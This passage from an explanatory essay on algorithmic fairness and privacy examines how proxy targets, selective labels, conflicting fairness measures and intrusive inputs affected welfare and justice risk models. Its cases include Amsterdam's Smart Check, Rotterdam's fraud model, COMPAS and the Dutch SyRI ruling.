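Their firmer evidence came from a synthetic version of Obermeyer and colleagues' data, which does include health. They trained two models to predict cost, one using all 150 inputs and one using only the 128 that described current health. The smaller model found more high-need patients and selected more Black patients at every programme size. Dropping inputs such as past spending therefore helped even though the target was still cost.

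A court could also choose a narrower target. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) describes a choice between arrests for violent crimes, which are more meaningful but scarce, and arrests for any offence, which are plentiful. Someone may be very likely to be arrested again for possessing drugs but very unlikely to hurt anyone, so violent arrests are closer to what a judge deciding on release needs to know. But their scarcity gives a model less to learn from, and they still depend on whom the police catch.

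### Outcomes that earlier decisions hid

Sometimes the recorded outcome is the one that matters, but earlier decisions determined whose outcomes were recorded. Researchers call such records selective labels. A court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if a judge releases that defendant. In the following invented example, judges dealt with 200 defendants, half of whom had previously missed a hearing.

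| | No earlier missed hearing | Earlier missed hearing |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 100 | 100 |
| Released | 90 | 20 |
| Released and missed trial | 9 | 2 |
| Rate among those released | 10% | 10% |
| Detained, outcome unknown | 10 | 80 |

A model trained on these records will predict that defendants who missed an earlier hearing are no more likely than others to miss trial. Its predictions will look accurate when tested on other released defendants, with 10% predicted to miss trial and about 10% doing so. But the judges may have released those 20 people because an employer or relative came to vouch for them, which is not in the records. If half of the 80 detained defendants would have missed trial, a court that trusted the model and released all 100 would expect 10 absences and get 42.

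The records show only that the rate lies between 2% and 82%, depending on what the 80 would have done. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) narrows such ranges with explicit assumptions about the unrecorded factors. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gets a single answer, but has to assume that every type of defendant had some chance of release. It also has to assume that release depended only on recorded factors and chance, which is false in the example.

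Even complete records are not enough to estimate the missing outcomes if judges never release a certain type of defendant, because there are no similar cases to learn from. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) proposes filling such gaps with experts' decisions where the experts consistently agree. This adds information, but any mistake the experts share becomes part of the training data.

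The same problem affects other fields. Liu and colleagues report that testing lending algorithms only on approved applicants misrepresents their accuracy and fairness for applicants as a whole. One person Guerdan and colleagues interviewed had built a model that predicted coeliac test results well, then realised that doctors had tested only patients who already looked ill. The team abandoned the project because the clinic planned to use the model on all patients. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) analyses systems in which the model's output determines whose outcomes are observed, as when a lender sees repayments only from applicants who score above its threshold.

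### Checking the target

The most direct remedy is to measure the construct independently. This may be affordable for a small sample, even if measuring everyone would cost too much. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest using such a sample to decide which inputs to keep. A welfare office could investigate some applications at random, which would also reveal problems in files that officials normally pass over. However, some honest applicants would face an investigation for the sake of better data. Liu and colleagues warn that collecting more data about people in criminal justice or child welfare can threaten privacy and consent.

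An agency can also compare several candidate targets. Liu and colleagues count it as evidence of validity if a conclusion holds for more than one target, or under different assumptions about how the target relates to the construct. Agreement is weaker evidence when the targets share a flaw. Arrests and convictions, for example, are both skewed if police watch one neighbourhood more closely. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) offers a quick way to compare targets in health data. In a sample of 1,024 records, its measure flagged cost as biased and chronic conditions as unbiased. The method still works only if the recorded outcomes include a better target.

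In hiring and admissions, the only labels available for training may be past human judgments. Amsterdam's welfare model likewise learned from officials' subjective view of which applications were "investigation worthy". In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) tested a remedy for biased labels on 1,112 applications to a master's programme. They treated the admissions officers' scores as correct, then added points for men and subtracted points for women before training their models. The models did not receive the applicants' gender, but numerical summaries of the essays, letters and CVs revealed it almost perfectly (AUC 99.6%). By the researchers' formula, the models would reproduce about 91% of the added gap between men and women.

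Isley and colleagues then replaced the summaries with hundreds of criteria written by experts, such as past coursework and work experience, and had a language model score each application on them. Models trained on these scores selected better-qualified cohorts with smaller disparities between men and women, even though the labels were still biased. But the researchers had created the bias themselves and knew the scores they were trying to recover. If real bias also affects the criteria, such as through what referees write about women, this method could preserve it.

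*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) proposes a check for cases where nobody can observe the construct. The evaluator names something the model should not be predicting, such as race, and tests whether the scores predict it less well than they predict acceptable outcomes. Coston applied the check to a model that used admission test scores and college grades to predict whether law students would get above-median grades in their first year. The model's AUC was 0.63 for those grades and 0.89 for whether a student was white. The model did not pass the test for race, and neither did a version trained to remove information about race.

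Part of this result is hard to interpret because the formal test compares the size of prediction errors. Race was the best-predicted outcome for 91% of students, but 93% of the students were white. Predicting "white" with 93% confidence for everyone would also give small errors for nearly all of them. The AUC is better evidence because it does not depend on how common an outcome is.

Coston also examined COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. Its scores predicted rearrest within two years (AUC 0.70) about as well as they predicted being under 25 (AUC 0.69), so the test could not establish that they measured more than youth. Coston treats such a result as inconclusive because a sound model can fail the test. Passing would also have limited meaning, since a model can predict rearrest better than it predicts age or race while rearrest remains a poor measure of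 crime. The data leave out defendants who stayed in jail, so selective labels affect the validity check too.

Some validity checks might have approved the hospital algorithm. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that a conventional check would have endorsed cost as a reliable, well-measured indicator of how much care people use. Comparing the health of Black and white patients with the same score exposed the fault, but this required records of illness and someone who thought to separate them by race.

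## How an overall score hides who bears the errors

A system's overall accuracy shows how often it makes mistakes but not who is harmed by them. Amsterdam built a model for screening welfare applications that was about equally accurate for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, at 60% and 58%. But among applicants who needed no investigation, it wrongly flagged 26% of Dutch applicants and 44% of non-Dutch applicants. The city looked for such differences before the model affected anyone, tried to remove them, and let outsiders check the results.

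### How Smart Check worked

In Amsterdam, a caseworker ordinarily reads each welfare application and passes suspicious ones to investigators, who can request bank statements, summon applicants to meetings and visit their homes. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to a city official's figures in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). In 2019 the city began designing a model, Smart Check, to take over the caseworkers' first screening. Its stated goals from the start were to investigate fewer people, find problems in a larger share of investigations, avoid bias against vulnerable groups and outperform the caseworkers.

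The model calculated a risk score from 15 inputs, including earlier benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid inputs such as postcodes that can stand in for ethnicity. It also chose a type of model whose workings are fairly easy to follow. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an enforcement officer. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, that officer checked whether the case deserved investigation, a colleague investigated it, and a third official made the decision.

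The training data came from 3,400 past investigations. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, these data not only had subjective labels but also overrepresented suspicious cases. More than half of the training cases were labeled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in their ordinary work.

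Several official bodies and the consulting firm Deloitte approved the project, but in March 2022 a council of benefit recipients and their advocates advised the city to stop it. The city removed some inputs the council had objected to, such as age, and continued the project.

### One model, several measures of fairness

The city first tried the model on applications made between April 2021 and March 2022. Staff rechecked the cases it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

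Data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records with Lighthouse Reports, so city staff ran the journalists' tests on the model and returned the totals. The first four rows below are the published figures for the original model, and the other three are calculated from them.

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.60% | 33.33% |
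| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those not needing investigation (false positive rate) | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Needed investigation (base rate) | 47.0% | 59.7% |
| Flagged, as a share of those needing investigation (recall) | 44.4% | 59.2% |
| Sorted correctly (accuracy) | 60.2% | 58.0% |

The base rates follow from the third and fourth rows. Wrongly flagged applicants make up 13.70% of all Dutch applicants and 25.86% of the Dutch applicants who needed no investigation. So 13.70 / 25.86, or 53%, of Dutch applicants needed no investigation, and the other 47% did. The same calculation gives a base rate of about 60% for non-Dutch applicants.

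These figures are far above the 7% that caseworkers usually flagged, and they are not estimates of how many Amsterdam applicants do something wrong. Both the figures and the fairness measures inherit any bias in the officials' labels. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) cites a study in which rebalanced hiring data seemed to produce parity on the usual measures, but separate data from an audit study showed that a disparity of about 10% remained.

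Even with perfect labels, the table would not settle whether the model was fair, because each row supports a different answer.

- **Statistical parity** requires equal flagging rates. The model failed this by a wide margin. In US employment law, a group's selection rate below 80% of the most favoured group's rate counts as evidence of adverse impact. If avoiding a flag is the favourable outcome, the ratio in Amsterdam was 72%.
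- **An equal false discovery rate** means that a flag is equally likely to be wrong in each group. By this measure the model was biased against Dutch applicants, whose flags were wrong more often.
- **An equal false positive rate** gives people who need no investigation the same risk of a flag in each group. By this measure the model was strongly biased against non-Dutch applicants.
- **An equal false positive share** spreads wrong flags evenly over everyone in each group. The city chose this measure because it wanted to share out the burden of needless investigations. It considered the false discovery rate too focused on efficiency.

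The gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants was 4 percentage points by the city's measure, but 18 points in false positive rates. The city measured wrong flags as a share of all applicants in each group, while the false positive rate includes only applicants who needed no investigation, and a smaller share of non-Dutch applicants were in that position. If the city had lowered the non-Dutch false positive share to the Dutch level of 13.70%, it would have met its own standard exactly. But a non-Dutch applicant who needed no investigation would still have had a 34% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for a Dutch one.

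### Why the measures conflict

A formula in Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, connects these quantities:

false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × recall

Here p is the base rate, and precision is the hit rate, the share of flags that are correct. The formula gives 0.470/0.530 × 0.396/0.604 × 0.444, or about 0.26, for Dutch applicants and 0.597/0.403 × 0.333/0.667 × 0.592, or about 0.44, for non-Dutch applicants. Both results match the table because the formula holds for any complete set of counts.

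If a model has the same precision and recall for both groups, the only part of the formula that still differs is p / (1 − p), which is 0.89 for Dutch applicants and 1.48 for non-Dutch applicants. The false positive rate must then be 1.67 times as high for the non-Dutch group, whatever method or data the designers use.

The COMPAS tool scores defendants' risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been labelled high risk. The developer, Northpointe, replied that Black and white defendants labelled high risk were equally likely to reoffend. Both findings were correct. In the data Chouldechova analysed, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so a high-risk label that was equally reliable for both groups had to produce unequal error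 rates.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They considered three conditions:

1. Calibration: among people in either group with a score of, say, 0.3, 30% have the outcome.
2. People who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.
3. People who do not have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.

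All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly. Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, give a short proof. Let A be the average score of people with the outcome and B the average score of people without it. By conditions 2 and 3, A and B are the same in both groups. Calibration makes each group's average score equal to its base rate, so p = pA + (1 − p)B in each group. Subtracting one group's equation from the other's gives

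p₁ − p₂ = (p₁ − p₂)(A − B)

If the base rates differ, A − B must equal 1. Since scores run from 0 to 1, everyone with the outcome must score 1 and everyone without it must score 0. The proof holds however the scores were produced, and Kleinberg and colleagues note that it applies equally to human decision-makers.

Checking more measures does not solve the problem either. Smola and Smola prove that if two groups' data differ at all, a model can satisfy any finite list of fairness measures and still fail another. Passing every possible measure is a very strict standard, because the one a model fails may compare something nobody cares about. They also show that adding well-chosen measures to the list shrinks the largest possible remaining difference.

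### What the theorems leave possible

The theorems rule out completely closing the gaps on all the measures at once, but a model with large gaps may have room to reduce several of them together. Lighthouse Reports goes further than the theorems when it writes that a smaller gap in false positive rates "will invariably" mean a larger gap in false discovery rates, flagging rates or both.

The Amsterdam figures provide two counterexamples. In one, a better model makes half as many errors of each kind in each group. In the other, the city keeps the same model but randomly discards a quarter of its flags on non-Dutch applicants. The table gives the gap between the groups in percentage points.

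| Gap in | Original model | Errors halved | A quarter of non-Dutch flags discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagging rate | 18.5 | 15.6 | 5.2 |
| False discovery rate | 6.3 | 1.1 | 6.3 |
| False positive share | 4.0 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| False positive rate | 18.0 | 9.0 | 7.1 |
| Recall | 14.8 | 7.4 | 0.0 |
| Accuracy | 2.2 | 1.1 | 6.6 |

Halving the errors reduces every gap. Randomly discarding some of the flags on non-Dutch applicants reduces four of the gaps and doesn't change the false discovery rate, but it makes the model less accurate for these applicants and misses more of their faulty applications. Such a lottery based on nationality would also be hard to defend, so the example only illustrates the arithmetic. The measures conflict once recall is equal, because discarding more flags would then bring the false positive rates closer together but open a new gap in recall.

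In *The Possibility of Fairness* (2023), Bell, Bynum and colleagues counted the combinations of false positive rate, false negative rate and precision that satisfy Chouldechova's formula in both groups if an organisation accepts small differences between the groups. When each measure could differ by up to 5 percentage points, they found many combinations if the base rates differed by less than 20 points. The difference in Amsterdam was about 13 points. They also found more combinations when base rates were close to 50%, as they were in the Amsterdam figures but probably not among applicants in general.

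Satisfying the formula does not guarantee that anyone can build such a model, so Bell and colleagues searched five real datasets for a set of people whose selection would meet all three constraints. In data on New Yorkers' travel times, they found such sets for racial groups whose base rates differed by up to 21 points, but in exam data from Ukraine they found none for rural and urban students taking German, whose base rates differed by 18 points. The search used the true outcomes, which a model does not have when it makes predictions, so it shows that a fair selection often exists but not that a model could find it.

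Practical methods have also progressed. In *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility*, Hsu, Nandy and Mazumder (2022) adjusted a model's outputs after training and improved three conflicting fairness measures at once, with little loss of performance.

Base rates can change too. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) analyses the case where people respond to how a system classifies them. An authority can then equalise the groups' base rates by changing the stakes of the decision, which makes equal error rates compatible with equal precision. But if one group finds it harder to comply with the rules, the authority may have to set different stakes for different groups, which is another form of unequal treatment.

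### When the fairness measure became the target

Amsterdam tried to correct its model by reweighting the training data. Among cases labelled investigation worthy, it gave more weight to applicants with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western one, and it did the reverse among the other cases. The retrained model therefore learned a weaker link between the investigation-worthy label and any patterns in its 15 inputs that distinguished non-Western applicants.

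This worked by the city's measure, since Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same false positive share. In the city's internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The project's manager told reporters that the team could continue because the model was fair.

However, the gap in false discovery rates grew substantially. This is unsurprising because the two groups have different base rates. If a model had a recall of 50% and a false positive rate of 30% in both groups, 40% of flags on Dutch applicants would be wrong, compared with 29% for non-Dutch applicants, a gap nearly twice the original one. A flag would then be weaker evidence against a Dutch applicant than against a non-Dutch one, and an investigator who knew this would have a reason to treat the two differently.

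The correction also affected people it was not meant for. Among applicants who needed no investigation, full-time parents were already more likely than others to be flagged, and this gap grew after the reweighting. The city did not notice because its bias analysis had not considered whether applicants had children, as it later confirmed. The city had also not tried to correct the model's bias by gender or age.

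The city had added fairness to its objective, but in practice this narrow goal meant applying one measure to one characteristic, and meeting it did not show how the model treated parents. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had similarly warned that reweighting might reduce bias against migrants overall while the model still discriminated against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain neighbourhoods. Such smaller groups are also harder to check because each contains fewer people.

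### The live pilot

In spring and summer 2023, the city used the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 real applications. The bias returned in the opposite direction. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men.

Lighthouse Reports also found that the model led to more investigations instead of fewer, and was barely more likely than caseworkers to pick out applications that deserved investigation. It attributes the extra flags to too low a threshold. The city had trained the model on data in which most cases deserved investigation, then applied it to a population in which few did. A higher threshold could have reduced the flags, but Lighthouse Reports found the reversal of the bias harder to explain.

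Chance may be part of the explanation. Suppose the pilot included 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, a relative difference of 22%. The 95% confidence interval for the gap would run from about −1 to +5 percentage points, so the data would be consistent with no bias. These numbers are invented, and the real ones may have been more or less conclusive, but a pilot of this size can easily miss a moderate bias or suggest one that does not exist.

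The city's own evaluation was more favourable. According to its research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, the city concluded that the model seemed to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The accounts also differ on whether caseworkers screened the same applications during the pilot. Lighthouse Reports says the model replaced the caseworkers completely, which would have left the city with no direct comparison.

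In November 2023, the official responsible for social affairs, Rutger Groot Wassink, ended the project because the city could not be sure it would prevent discrimination. The city council agreed the following April. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

### Whether an algorithm can be fair at all

Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, argues that fairness belongs to the whole process of making decisions, including the officials, the rules and the options open to the people affected. An algorithm's error rates are a poor guide to how that process treats people. For example, when Kentucky introduced risk scores for bail, white defendants benefited more than Black defendants, even though release rates rose by similar amounts for both groups within each county. The difference arose because judges in mostly white rural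 counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed urban areas.

A system with equal error rates can still be open to other objections. Narayanan asks whether COMPAS would have been just if ProPublica had found no racial disparity, since some people object to detaining anyone for a crime they have not yet committed. In hiring, vendors advertise that their screening tools have passed bias audits, but a tool that scores people at random could pass one too. Narayanan knows of no vendor that has let outsiders test whether its tools predict job performance.

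Hilde Weerts, a computer scientist who studied fairness methods for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, says in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination* that these methods can measure how much more often a system selects men than women, but cannot determine whether there is a good reason for the difference. She also warns against optimising a model under a single fairness constraint, because it can be satisfied in countless ways, many of which do not serve its purpose. For example, Amsterdam could have equalised its false positive shares by wrongly flagging more Dutch people, without helping anyone.

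The measures are still useful. The city used them to find the original model's bias before it affected any applicants, and they gave the city a reason to stop after the pilot. Narayanan accepts them as diagnostics that can help people notice a problem in the wider process, but objects to treating them as constraints for a model to satisfy. Amsterdam used its chosen measure in both ways, and the trouble with parents came from using it as a constraint.

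The bias remained after the city ended the project. While developing Smart Check, the city had also tested its caseworkers and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, pointed out that by dropping it, the city had chosen to return to the caseworkers' process. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human officials, whose bias the city had made no systematic attempt to correct. A member of the council of benefit recipients agreed that the old process was discriminatory and added that the council had always said so.

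Human bias is also harder to examine. Anyone with the Smart Check model can change one input in an application, rerun the model and see how the score changes, which isn't possible with the judgments of many caseworkers. Narayanan acknowledges that bias is easier to measure in a centralised automated system. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but postponed it several times. In the City of Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, a letter to the council, Groot Wassink announced a trial that would add random checks to those prompted by suspicion, to see whether bias plays a role.

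## Privacy costs that an accuracy test does not register

Amsterdam's welfare model used 15 inputs. Rotterdam's used 315, including how many days a person had struggled with psychological problems and how long they had been with their partner. An accuracy test gives no reason to prefer the shorter list, because it counts any input that improves the predictions as a gain, however much that input intrudes on people's privacy.

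Let A(S) be the accuracy of the best possible model that uses the set of inputs S. Adding another input, x, cannot make the best possible model worse, because that model can simply ignore x:

A(S ∪ {x}) ≥ A(S)

Real models learn from limited data and can mistake coincidences for patterns, so too many inputs may reduce accuracy on new cases. Collecting data also costs money. Both are reasons to limit the inputs, but neither depends on how private the information is. If a city already holds the records, using a note about someone's mental health costs it no more than using their postcode.

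### Rotterdam's 315 inputs

From 2017, Rotterdam used a model built with the consulting firm Accenture to score about 30,000 welfare recipients for their risk of breaking benefit rules. Each year the city investigated the roughly 1,000 people with the highest scores, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Methodology*. Some only had to show documents, but others had a home visit in which investigators reportedly went through the laundry and counted toothbrushes. The city suspended the model in 2021.

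van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes (2025), in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, list some of the inputs with the city's figures for their importance to the model, on a scale where the most important input scores 100.

| Input | Relative importance | Removed in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 100.00 | No |
| Days exempt from job applications for medical reasons | 13.82 | Yes |
| Length of current relationship | 12.44 | No |
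| Mother's age when her first child was born | 11.17 | No |
| Psychological problems that hinder work | 7.33 | Yes |
| Spoken Dutch | 3.84 | Yes |
| Number of past unmarried relationships | 0.45 | No |

WIRED's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023) reports that another 54 inputs came from caseworkers' opinions. In one field, the software recorded any comment as a 1 and no comment as a 0, so praise and criticism had the same effect on the score. *Rotterdam Risk Scores*, a website that lets anyone run the model, shows that the model also used data on addiction problems and the number of words a social worker had written.

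The city gained little from all this information. Its own evaluation found the model only 50% better than random selection, and random checks found deliberate or accidental rule breaches in about 21% of recipients. If the 50% refers to the hit rate, 1,000 investigations would uncover about 315 breaches with the model and 210 with random selection. To find the additional 105, the city processed hundreds of details on 30,000 people and did not investigate about 29,000 of them that year.

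Outsiders know this much because journalists spent nearly two years obtaining the code, the model and its documentation. The city refused to release the training data, citing privacy, but sent charts of each input. The file containing the charts turned out to include the training data, with records, without names or postcodes, for all 12,707 people.

To test the effect of an input, the journalists copied these records, changed one characteristic for everyone and ran the model again. People were 2.2 times as likely to get a high-risk score with poor Dutch as with good Dutch. Women were 1.25 times as likely to get one as otherwise identical men. When the journalists changed several characteristics together, a migrant mother was more than five times as likely as a single Dutch man to be flagged. The model did not use ethnicity, but about 20 of its inputs concerned language, which can reveal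 ethnicity.

### The SyRI judgment

Systeem Risico Indicatie, or SyRI, was a Dutch government system that linked records from municipalities, the tax authority, benefit agencies and other bodies to look for fraud. The law let it use 17 categories of data, including people's work, taxes, housing, education, pensions and debts. A processing agency replaced names with codes, compared the records with a secret risk model and restored the identities of possible offenders. Government analysts then decided whom to name in a "risk report". A report could stay on a register for two years, and nobody had to tell the people concerned.

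Several civil society groups challenged the law under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life. A state may interfere with this right only if the interference has a basis in law, serves one of the purposes the article lists and is necessary in a democratic society. Necessity requires a pressing social need and a fair balance between the public benefit and the intrusion (proportionality). The state must also have no less intrusive way to achieve its purpose (subsidiarity).

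The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) accepts the government's argument that fighting fraud was a legitimate purpose and a pressing need. In the government's uncontested estimates, welfare fraud alone amounted to between €500 million and €1 billion. The claimants argued that SyRI's projects had produced no results, but the court held that the government did not have to prove the system's effectiveness in advance to show a pressing need.

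The court found the law disproportionate for several reasons taken together. The government maintained that SyRI used a simple decision tree to compare existing records, but the court could not check this because the government would not disclose the risk model, in case people adjusted their behaviour. The court also could not tell whether the model linked fraud to poverty or an immigrant background, a particular concern because the government had used SyRI only in "problem" districts. People who did not know about a risk report could also hardly defend themselves against it.

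Another reason was the amount of data. The court found it hard to imagine any personal data that the 17 categories left out. Each participating body judged whether its own records were necessary, but no independent reviewer assessed the combined intrusion on privacy before a project began. The government had carried out a data protection impact assessment for the law as a whole but not for individual projects.

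The court struck down the provisions on SyRI, but it did not forbid risk profiling and left in place the general power of agencies to exchange data. It distinguished SyRI from earlier cases in which Dutch courts had allowed agencies to link a limited set of data using objective criteria. Its objections concerned secrecy, scale and the lack of independent review, so a higher hit rate would not have resolved any of them.

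The government's reason for secrecy is also weaker for some models than others. Rotterdam similarly argued that fraudsters could exploit its model if it were public. Lighthouse Reports' *How We Did It* (2023) recounts the journalists' reply that hardly anyone can change their age, the model's most important input.

### Reuse, inference and leakage

Privacy can suffer even if an agency collected every record lawfully. The first danger is reuse for a new purpose. In a 2005 project called Waterproof, Dutch authorities used water companies' consumption figures to check the living arrangements of welfare recipients in 65 municipalities. The companies had these figures because people used water at home. The data protection authority criticised the project.

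Rotterdam reused information that people had disclosed to get help. Someone might have told a caseworker about their depression to be excused from applying for jobs, and the model then used both the illness and the exemption to estimate fraud risk. The caseworkers' manual did not mention that the model used their notes, so they could not have warned the people they were writing about. The Hague court recognised that weak privacy protection also makes people less willing to provide information at all. An accuracy test on existing records cannot detect what people have stopped reporting.

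Software can also infer facts that nobody disclosed. Water use may suggest that a person who claims to live alone has a partner. Danish authorities have based fraud scores partly on software's guesses about who someone sleeps with, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023). A wrong guess can lead to a needless investigation. A correct guess exposes something the person chose not to tell, but an accuracy test counts only wrong guesses as failures.

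A trained model can itself leak information about the people in its training data. Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026), in *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, describe several kinds of attack:

- **Membership inference** reveals whether a particular person's record was in the training data. Models are often more confident about records they were trained on, so an attacker can submit someone's details and look for unusual confidence. Rotterdam trained its model on people it had investigated, so a successful attack would reveal that someone had been under investigation.
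- **Attribute inference** reveals a sensitive detail about people in the training data. An attacker who knows the rest of a person's record, and the outcome, can try each possible value of the missing detail and see which fits the model's output best.
- **Distribution inference** reveals a fact about the group, such as the share of women in the training data.
- **Data reconstruction** recovers training records from the model.

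Restricting access to a model makes such attacks harder, but it also prevents the outside scrutiny that the Hague court found missing. Rotterdam's leak required no such attack, because the records were in the file the city sent.

### Remove an input and measure the loss

The owner of a system can measure how much an input improves accuracy by removing it, retraining the model and checking how far accuracy falls. Someone then has to judge whether that improvement justifies the intrusion on privacy.

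Suppose the invented city's tool reads the application form, bank transactions and health records of all 10,000 applicants. It flags 1,000 applications, 500 of them correctly. The city tests three less intrusive versions, each of which also flags 1,000 applications.

| Data used | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Accuracy | Sensitive records read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form, bank and health records | 500 | 500 | 93.0% | 10,000 bank, 10,000 health |
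| Form and bank records | 490 | 510 | 92.8% | 10,000 bank |
| Form, then bank records for a shortlist | 480 | 520 | 92.6% | 2,000 bank |
| Form only | 400 | 600 | 91.0% | None |

The health records improve accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, so a builder who cares only about accuracy would keep them. The city reads 10,000 people's health records to find ten more faulty applications and spare ten honest applicants an investigation. That is 1,000 health records for each extra faulty application found, which would be hard to justify.

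The case for using bank records is stronger. Without them, the city would miss another 90 faulty applications and investigate another 90 honest people, who might then have to hand over their bank statements anyway. But the city could get 80 of the 90 extra correct flags by using the form to shortlist 2,000 people and reading only their bank records. To justify reading everyone's, it would have to show that the last ten correct flags are worth reading the records of 8,000 more people.

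A difference of ten flags could easily be due to chance, so the city should repeat the comparison on several samples. It should also remove related inputs together. Rotterdam could have dropped spoken Dutch with almost no loss of accuracy if other inputs carried the same information, but the intrusion would have remained. Because inputs can overlap in this way, Rotterdam's importance figures do not show how much accuracy it would have lost by removing an input. They are still useful for choosing which inputs to test first, such as past relationships, which scored 0.45.

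The list of inputs can be examined before there is a model to test. Van Schie and colleagues recommend examining it in light of how the welfare system has treated people. They found that Rotterdam's list contained plenty of information about people's identities and circumstances but lacked obvious facts, such as how much benefit a person had received and whether they met the conditions for it. These facts bear more directly on whether a payment is correct than a person's past relationships do.

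### When protecting privacy hides discrimination

Using less personal data can make a system harder to check for bias. Rotterdam refused to tell the journalists which people in the training data had broken the rules. Lighthouse Reports says the city refused on privacy grounds. The journalists could show that the model flagged some groups more often, but without that information they could not calculate each group's error rates.

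A city can let outsiders check for bias without handing over records. Amsterdam did this by running the journalists' tests itself. Rotterdam discussed letting journalists test the real data on an isolated computer and take away only aggregate results, but no agreement followed.

Another option is synthetic data: invented records with statistical patterns similar to the real ones. The journalists generated such a dataset for Rotterdam, and most of their results stayed much the same. However, in a simple comparison of men and women, the model flagged women more often in the real training data but men slightly more often in the synthetic data. An auditor with only the synthetic records would have got the direction of the difference wrong.

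Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee against leakage. It requires a randomised procedure M, such as one that trains a model or publishes a statistic, to give nearly the same results whether or not any one person's record is in the data. For any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one person's record, and any set of possible results T,

P(M(D) ∈ T) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ T)

A smaller ε gives stronger protection. If ε is 0.1, including someone's record can raise the probability of any result by at most about 11%.

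The usual way to achieve this is to add random noise, and the noise matters more for small groups. With ε = 0.1, a standard method of publishing a count gives a figure that is off by an average of 10 people. Rotterdam's training data included only 52 people under 27, so an error of 10 would be 19% of that group but less than 0.1% of the other 12,655. Training a model with differential privacy is more complicated, but small groups face a similar problem because the noise obscures patterns more when the model has fewer records to learn them from. Bosri and colleagues cite 2019 work by Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov, which found that differential privacy can reduce accuracy disproportionately for minority groups.

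Making models fairer can also weaken privacy, since some methods for doing so increase the risk of membership inference. Differential privacy protects only against leakage about individuals in the data. It would not have stopped Rotterdam from collecting details of people's relationships or using them to decide whom to investigate.

### Which trade-offs people accept

Bosri and colleagues surveyed 777 people in the United States in 2025 to find out what they would give up. Each participant considered one hypothetical system, for setting health insurance premiums, screening job applicants, deciding prison sentences or setting mortgage rates. They first rated how acceptable it would be for a human or a machine to make the assessment. They then chose between pairs of goods, such as fairness and privacy, using four options that ranged from fully protecting one to fully protecting the other, with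 no neutral option.

Participants preferred human decisions in every scenario except insurance. For job applications, 76% found a human assessment acceptable, while 44% found an automated one acceptable. When they had to choose between accuracy and fairness, 68% to 80% favoured accuracy, depending on the scenario.

Their choices between fairness and privacy varied more. When the privacy risk was membership inference, 76% favoured fairness in hiring and 63% in prison sentencing, but 60% favoured privacy for mortgages, as did a smaller majority for insurance. The pattern was similar for distribution inference.

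The type of decision may not fully explain these differences, because the sensitive information also changed. It was a criminal record in the hiring scenario, wealth in the prison scenario, mental health in the insurance scenario and membership of a minority in the mortgage scenario. Some participants accepted the leak in hiring because they thought an employer should know about criminal records. But membership inference exposes people in the training data, who aren't necessarily applying for the job, so these participants may have misunderstood the trade-off.

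The large majorities for accuracy also depend on how the survey described the choice. The unbiased option gave a "highly incorrect" result, while the most accurate option strongly favoured people with brown hair but was otherwise correct. Many participants considered inaccurate results unfair in themselves, and some thought favouring one group was less harmful than marginalising another. The answers might have been different if the survey had described the same bias as a penalty for everyone without brown hair, or had named a group that already faces discrimination.

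## Mass errors and the loss of a fair procedure

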